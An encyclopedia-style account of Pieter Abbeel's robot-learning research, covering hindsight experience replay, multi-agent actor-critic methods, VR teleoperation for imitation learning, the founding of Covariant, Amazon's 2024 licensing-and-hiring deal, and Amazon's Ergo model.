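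In a four-bit example, the agent starts at 0000 and the target is 1111. The agent flips the first bit, the third, the first again and then the second, passing through 1000, 1010 and 0010 before ending at 0110. It never reaches the target, so its rewards are −1, −1, −1, −1. HER keeps this record and adds a copy with 0110 as the target, in which the rewards are −1, −1, −1, 0.

The copy is a truthful record, because the target influences which bit the agent chooses but not what happens when it flips that bit. Learning from it does require an off-policy algorithm, one that can use actions chosen under a different policy or for a different goal. Trust Region Policy Optimization can't do this, since it learns from the current policy's own attempts. For the bits, Andrychowicz and colleagues used DQN, the method with which DeepMind had learned Atari games. It trains a network Q(s,a,g) to estimate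 the total future reward of taking action a in situation s when the goal is g, by moving the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′,a′,g)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With 1111 as the goal, every r is −1 and no flip looks better than another. With 0110 as the goal, the last flip earned 0, so its estimate rises, and through the second term the estimate for the flip before it rises too. Since the goal is an input to the network, experience with many different goals can add up to a general rule (flip a bit that differs from the target), which also works for targets the agent has never reached. DQN alone solved the problem for up to 13 bits. With HER it solved it for up to 50.

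The robot experiments used a simulated arm and DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous movements. In DDPG, a critic network estimates Q, and an actor network chooses the movement and learns to maximize that estimate. The arm had to push a box to a target on the table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or lift a box to a target in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks, and adding a bonus for rarely visited situations helped somewhat, but only with sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. The best version replayed each step with four or eight goals that the arm reached later in the same attempt, and sliding was nearly perfect only with this version.

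Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried the traditional remedy, a reward based on the distance between the object and its target. No version succeeded on any task, with or without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because moving it the wrong way was penalised more than leaving it alone. The reward formulas were simple, and a specialist might have designed one that worked, but HER was meant to make such design unnecessary.

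For the lifting task, the researchers started half of the training attempts with the box already in the arm's grip. At first they could not train any policy for the task without this, probably because an untrained arm almost never lifts anything, so all the goals it reaches by accident are on the table. They later found that the head start was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the lifting task in September without the head start. HER alone failed every time, but HER combined with demonstrations did much better.

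On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained with exact positions, while the real arm had to estimate the box's position from camera images. After retraining with random errors of about a centimetre in the observations, a small-scale form of domain randomization, it succeeded in all five. Five trials are very few, but Peng and colleagues also used HER to train their puck-pushing policy, which they tested more thoroughly. HER suits goals that a program can identify from any situation, such as the position of a box, but is harder to apply when the goal is to do something gently. The HER paper's ten authors, including Abbeel, all listed only OpenAI as their affiliation.

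### Several agents at once

A month before HER, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, extended DDPG to groups of agents that learn at the same time. In such groups, an action that once worked for an agent may fail later because the other agents have changed their policies. Their method, MADDPG, gives every agent its own critic, which sees the observations and actions of all the agents during training. Once everyone's actions are known, the outcome does not depend on how their policies have changed. The actors see only their own observations, and after training they work without the critics. In one test, a speaker knew which of three coloured landmarks was the right one, and a listener had to go there. With DDPG and other single-agent methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks,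 while with MADDPG it reached the right one 84% of the time. Because each agent has its own critic, the agents can also have conflicting aims. In another test, two agents learned to stand at different landmarks so that an opponent could not tell which was the real target. Lowe and colleagues acknowledged that the critic's input grows with the number of agents, and suggested letting it consider only an agent's neighbours. Abbeel listed Berkeley and OpenAI as his affiliations, and the other five listed one or more of McGill University, Berkeley and OpenAI. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) still included MADDPG in its comparison.

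### What became of the methods

OpenAI continued the robot research after Abbeel left, and its *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) cites both papers on randomization. The best-known result came a year later in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), in which a five-fingered hand solved the cube using networks trained only in simulation. The range of random variation widened automatically during training. Policies with a memory showed signs of adapting to the real hand while controlling it, much as an RL² agent adapts to a new maze. Abbeel was not an author of this paper, but five of his co-authors on HER were.

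The work ended soon afterwards. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), OpenAI dated the decision to October 2020 and explained that other approaches, such as RL with human feedback, brought faster progress. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of most of these robot papers, said that progress was enormous wherever data were plentiful and that a lack of data had held robotics back. The research had started from this same problem. Simulators had supplied practice for a hand and a cube, but that practice was less varied than the text on which language models learn.

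OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024, when it was hiring engineers to train models for its partners' robots, according to *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024). By October 2026 it was building its own humanoid, according to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026). A month later it dissolved its robotics team for the second time and moved the researchers to other teams. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) connected this second closure with the use of OpenAI's general-purpose models to run robots.

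Sim-to-real transfer also developed elsewhere. Abbeel and Duan, by then at Amazon, were among the leaders of the team that produced *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which combines imitation, RL and random variation to train a humanoid robot. It starts from recordings of people carrying boxes or climbing onto platforms. A person's movements don't fit a robot with different proportions, and scaling them can push the robot's hands through the box. The program therefore links points on the body, the object and the ground into a mesh. It then looks for the robot poses that distort the mesh least while keeping the feet from sliding, the joints within their limits and solid things from passing through each other. It can also adapt one recording to other box sizes or platform heights. RL in a simulator then trains a policy to follow these movements, with five reward terms and random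 variation in four aspects of the robot, such as its balance and the noise in its sensors.

Without further training, a real robot carried a 4.6 kg chair to a platform, used it as a step to climb up, jumped off and rolled to absorb the landing. It also did a backflip off a wall in five out of five attempts. When Yang and colleagues only varied the shapes and positions of objects during training, without generating new movements to match, the policies did poorly because they could not explore far from the one movement they had. The policy senses the robot's body but not the chair or the platform, so it depends on both being where the planned movement assumes they are.

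## Return to Berkeley and the founding of Embodied Intelligence, later Covariant

By 7 November 2017, Abbeel had left OpenAI and founded Embodied Intelligence, a company that planned to sell software for teaching robots new tasks. Chen and Duan left OpenAI with him. The fourth founder was Tianhao Zhang, a Berkeley student who had done research at Microsoft.

### Leaving OpenAI

Accounts of how long Abbeel spent at OpenAI range from "over a year" to two years. The best figure is sixteen months, which some accounts give. Counted from June 2016, when he likely began full-time work, sixteen months ends in October 2017, when his newest papers still listed OpenAI and Embodied Intelligence was a few weeks from its launch. The two-year figure comes from Wilkins, in *Why Did a "Star" A.I. Expert Leave Elon Musk's OpenAI?*, published the week Embodied Intelligence launched. It cannot be right for full-time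 work, because OpenAI was not yet two years old, and it is close only if one counts from December 2015, when Abbeel was an adviser.

Abbeel returned to Berkeley from leave and divided his time between the university and his own company. According to later biographies, he also continued to advise OpenAI. The news reports of November 2017 don't mention this, but it is plausible because he had advised OpenAI before joining and had just published papers with its researchers.

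Abbeel said he left because he wanted to put the research to use. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI researcher, had recently gone to Tesla to direct its work on AI. In a New York Times story that Gulf News ran as *Researchers quit Musk for robotics start-up*, Abbeel described Karpathy as "stepping out of the research mode" and added, "That same thing goes for us." He also said, "We now have teachable robots." Nothing Abbeel said in the story suggests a break with Elon Musk, although the headline does. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no plans for commercial products, so anyone who wanted to sell robot software would have had to do it somewhere else.

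Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm, led a $7 million investment in Embodied Intelligence, less than OpenAI had spent in 2016. Amplify's founder, Sunil Dhaliwal, argued that industrial robots follow movements specified to the millimetre, and that most real problems can't be solved that way. According to MIT Technology Review's *These AI Hotshots Plan to Reboot Manufacturing by Jumping Inside Robots* (2017), Embodied Intelligence wanted its robots to pick complex shapes out of bins, assemble electronic components and handle wires, cables and fabrics. It planned to use RL, imitation learning and methods that learn from few examples, which the founders had all worked on at OpenAI. Abbeel expected the biggest gain in speed to come from having people give demonstrations in virtual reality. "You can put on a VR headset and immerse yourself inside the ..." he said.

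### Demonstrations in virtual reality

A few weeks before the launch, Zhang, McCarthy and five colleagues, including Chen and Abbeel, had tested this idea in *Deep Imitation Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks from Virtual Reality Teleoperation* (2017).

Demonstrations good enough for a robot to learn from are hard to record. If a person guides the robot's arm by hand, the person's own arms appear in the camera images, but they will be missing when the robot works alone. If the person steers the robot from across the room, they may react to an object that the robot's camera can't see, so the images don't show the reason for the movement.

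Zhang and colleagues steered the robot remotely (teleoperation) using a virtual-reality system that cost $600. The robot was a PR2, a two-armed research machine with a camera on its head that measures distance as well as colour. Software turned the camera's output into a cloud of coloured points, which the operator saw through the headset as objects in a virtual room. The robot's head turns less freely than a human head, so sending two camera images straight to the operator's eyes, though simpler, could have caused motion sickness. In the virtual room, the view followed the operator's head immediately but still showed only what the robot's camera had recorded.

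The software set the robot gripper's target to the position of the operator's hand controller ten times a second. When an object blocked the gripper, the gripper pushed harder the further it was from its target. The operator could therefore press on an object by moving the controller past the point of contact, which matters for tasks such as fitting one part into another.

A network then learned from the recordings by behavioural cloning. It received the current colour and depth images and the gripper's last five positions, and had to output the operator's movement at that moment. Besides the usual measures of error, the training penalised the angle between the two movements:

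arccos(u·û / (‖u‖ ‖û‖))

Here u is the operator's movement and û is the network's. Suppose the operator moves the gripper 2 cm to the right. A network that moves it 1 cm to the right is off by 1 cm, and so is one that moves it 2 cm to the right and 1 cm up. The usual measures treat these errors as equal, even though the first makes the gripper arrive late and the second makes it miss. The angle between u and û is 0° in the first case and about 27° in the second.

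The network also had to predict where the gripper was and where it would be at the end of the demonstration. The recording already contained both positions, so nobody had to label them. On the task of putting a toy apple on a plate, training the network to make these predictions raised the success rate from 80% to 96% with 109 demonstrations, and from 26% to 53% with 55.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of ten tasks, with the same network design and training settings, and tested it on the real robot from new starting positions:

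| Task | Demonstrations | Minutes | Success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach for a bottle | 200 | 13.7 | 91.6 |
| Grasp a toy hammer | 180 | 11.1 | 97.2 |
| Push a block to a target | 175 | 16.9 | 98.9 |
| Fit the wheels on a toy plane | 319 | 25.0 | 87.5 |
| Insert a block into a shape sorter | 206 | 12.7 | 85.7 |
| Get a hammer's claws under a nail | 215 | 13.6 | 87.5 |
| Put an apple on a plate | 109 | 12.3 | 96.0 |
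| Drop an apple in a bowl, then push the bowl | 100 | 14.5 | 83.3 |
| Move two fruits in turn | 60 | 11.6 | 80.0 |
| Pick up a crumpled cloth | 100 | 10.1 | 97.4 |

The demonstrations for all ten tasks took less than two and a half hours in total. The block-stacking policy in *One-Shot Imitation Learning* had needed far more demonstrations, but it could then perform new stacking tasks, while each of these policies could perform only one task. On the nail task, the success rate rose from 50% with 4.2 minutes of demonstrations to 77.8% with 7.3 minutes and 88.9% with 12.2 minutes, so more data would probably have helped further.

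The policies also worked in some situations outside their training. One pushed a block that started 10 cm lower than any in the demonstrations, and another got the hammer under a nail that had moved 3.5 cm. But they often moved slowly, took detours or paused. The policy for the shape sorter sometimes froze with the block less than 3 mm from the slot.

Longer tasks were harder. If moving one fruit succeeds 96% of the time, two independent moves should both succeed about 92% of the time, but the policy for two fruits succeeded only 80% of the time. It had fewer demonstrations to learn from, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is a known weakness of behavioural cloning, in which a small error takes the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered, and it then makes a larger error.

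These rates were high for so little data, but too low for a factory. A robot that picks up one item every six seconds and fails 3% of the time would need help 18 times an hour.

### Software or hardware

Abbeel argued that software was the main obstacle to useful robots. In a speech at Berkeley, he showed a 2008 video of a robot sweeping a floor, unloading a dishwasher and bringing a beer to a man on a couch, all while an engineer steered it. Because the robot could do housework under human control, Abbeel concluded that what remained was "largely a computer science problem", Gulf News reported. "We have the hardware that can do the job," he said. The teleoperation experiments support the same argument, because in every demonstration an ordinary robot did the task when a person made the decisions.

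Cong Wang, a roboticist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology who had been at Berkeley with Abbeel, disagreed about the hardware. He told Wilkins that Abbeel had to speed up the videos of most of his demonstrations, by as much as 50 times. "The robot knows what to do, but it can only do it slowly," he said, and making it faster would run into the limits of its motors. The 2008 video shows that a robot can unload a dishwasher, but not that it can do so fast enough to be worth buying.

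Wang also had "no idea how to cash out that thing as an industry", although he believed that learning would change robotics. He compared the new companies to early telecommunications firms, which bought up bandwidth before anyone knew what to do with it.

Robert Howe, a professor of robotics at Harvard, doubted the methods themselves. He told the New York Times that researchers were throwing machine learning at many robotics problems and that "it produces just enough results that people can trumpet it". Geoffrey Hinton took Abbeel's side, calling it obvious that learning was "what you need to build flexible, agile robotics". Both could be right, since learning may be necessary for flexible robots and still have been too unreliable to sell in 2017.

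### From factories to warehouses

In January 2020 the company launched publicly under a new name, Covariant, with robots that pick goods in warehouses. Warehouse picking had been only a small part of the original plan, which put factories first. In the New York Times story, sorting "a bucket of random holiday gifts" in a warehouse was one example, alongside installing car parts.

The results of the teleoperation paper suggest a reason for the change. The robot succeeded about 97% of the time at grasping a hammer and picking up a cloth, but only 86 to 88% of the time at the three tasks that, like assembly, required precise alignment. A robot that picks goods can be a centimetre off and can try again if it drops something. The goods also vary too much for anyone to program each movement in advance, which gives learning a clear advantage over conventional automation. Picking robots already had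 customers by 2017, when, according to MIT Technology Review, a company called Kindred was using teleoperation and RL to pick goods for the clothing maker Gap.

Covariant introduced RFM-1 in March 2024, according to Sacra's *Amazon Internalizing Robotics Intelligence*. RFM-1 is a foundation model, meaning a large network trained on broad data for use in many tasks. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* reports that a robot using RFM-1 can follow commands given as text or images, answer questions and ask for further instructions. By contrast, each of the 2017 policies could do only the task in its demonstrations.

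By then Covariant maintained hundreds of robots. Investors had valued it at $625 million in April 2023, according to The Decoder's *Amazon acqui-hires Covariant for foundational robotics models and key AI talent*. Customers were using the robots for real work, which supports Abbeel's claim that existing hardware was good enough for picking. These figures do less to resolve Wang's doubts about the business, because a few hundred robots is a small number after almost seven years and a valuation reflects investors' hopes rather than earnings.

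### The Amazon deal of August 2024

On 30 August 2024 Amazon announced an agreement with Covariant. Amazon said it received a "non-exclusive license" to Covariant's robotic foundation models, and that Abbeel, Chen, Duan and a group of researchers joined Amazon. GeekWire reported that about a quarter of Covariant's staff were to move, which would be about 40 people based on the total of 160 given by Supply Chain Digest (2024). Covariant was to continue on its own. Ted Stinson, previously the chief operating officer, and Zhang, the only founder who stayed, took over Covariant, according to Robotics 24/7's *Amazon hires three of the founders of AI robotics company Covariant*.

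The deal was formally a licence combined with hiring, so later articles that call it an acquisition are wrong on that point. Whether it was an acquisition in practice is harder to say. The Decoder thought it effectively was, and a whistleblower argued the same to regulators. Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025), summarising a Washington Post report, says the complaint accused Amazon of illegally disguising a purchase that the authorities would have blocked. The complaint put the price at $380 million, more than three times the $119.5 million above which companies usually have to notify the American authorities before a merger.

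Under a non-exclusive licence, Covariant would keep its technology and could sell it to anyone, so it would still be a competitor even without its founders. But the whistleblower alleged that the terms restricted such sales and left Covariant a "zombie" company. If so, the licence was non-exclusive in name only. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American antitrust agencies, confirmed that it was reviewing the complaint, which does not mean that it agreed with it.

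Amazon had made a similar deal with Adept, another AI start-up, in June 2024. In February 2026, three United States senators wrote to both antitrust agencies about such deals, known as reverse acqui-hires, arguing that the practice "appears to be a tactic to evade antitrust scrutiny" (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026).

Amazon probably attracted the researchers because of its scale. It had over 750,000 robots at the time of the deal and later more than a million. Sacra argued that every pick, miss and retry in Amazon's warehouses could become training data, more than most independent laboratories can collect. That would partly relieve the shortage of data that had led Abbeel's group at OpenAI to train in simulators. The benefit is smaller than the number of robots suggests, however, because many of them only carry goods, and their data would be of little use for training a robot arm to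 grasp.

### Frontier Model Research

Abbeel's work at Amazon later widened from robots to general-purpose AI models. He now heads Frontier Model Research, a group Amazon formed around the beginning of 2026 under Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of its AI. In June, DeSantis admitted that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier" and said he hoped to close the gap with competitors within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

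A month later Amazon stopped developing most of its existing Nova models, including those that generated images and video. It had already closed another AI laboratory. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was shifting resources to Abbeel's group, which was to build a single new flagship model in time for the company's autumn conference.

At that conference, on 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for writing software and carrying out long office tasks. Abbeel's group built it. Amazon's announcement has the byline "Written by Amazon Frontier Model Research (FMR)" (Amazon, 2026), and Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, called Ergo the group's first model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses 55 billion at a time, and anyone can download and modify it.

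Ergo was among the best models with freely available weights but had not caught up with the leading closed ones. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, it scored 74.2%, behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9% and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3%. On software tasks from Amazon's businesses, which the group had kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4%, compared with 58.6% for Kimi and 85.3% for Opus 5.5. The gap was widest on Amazon's test of very long tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%.
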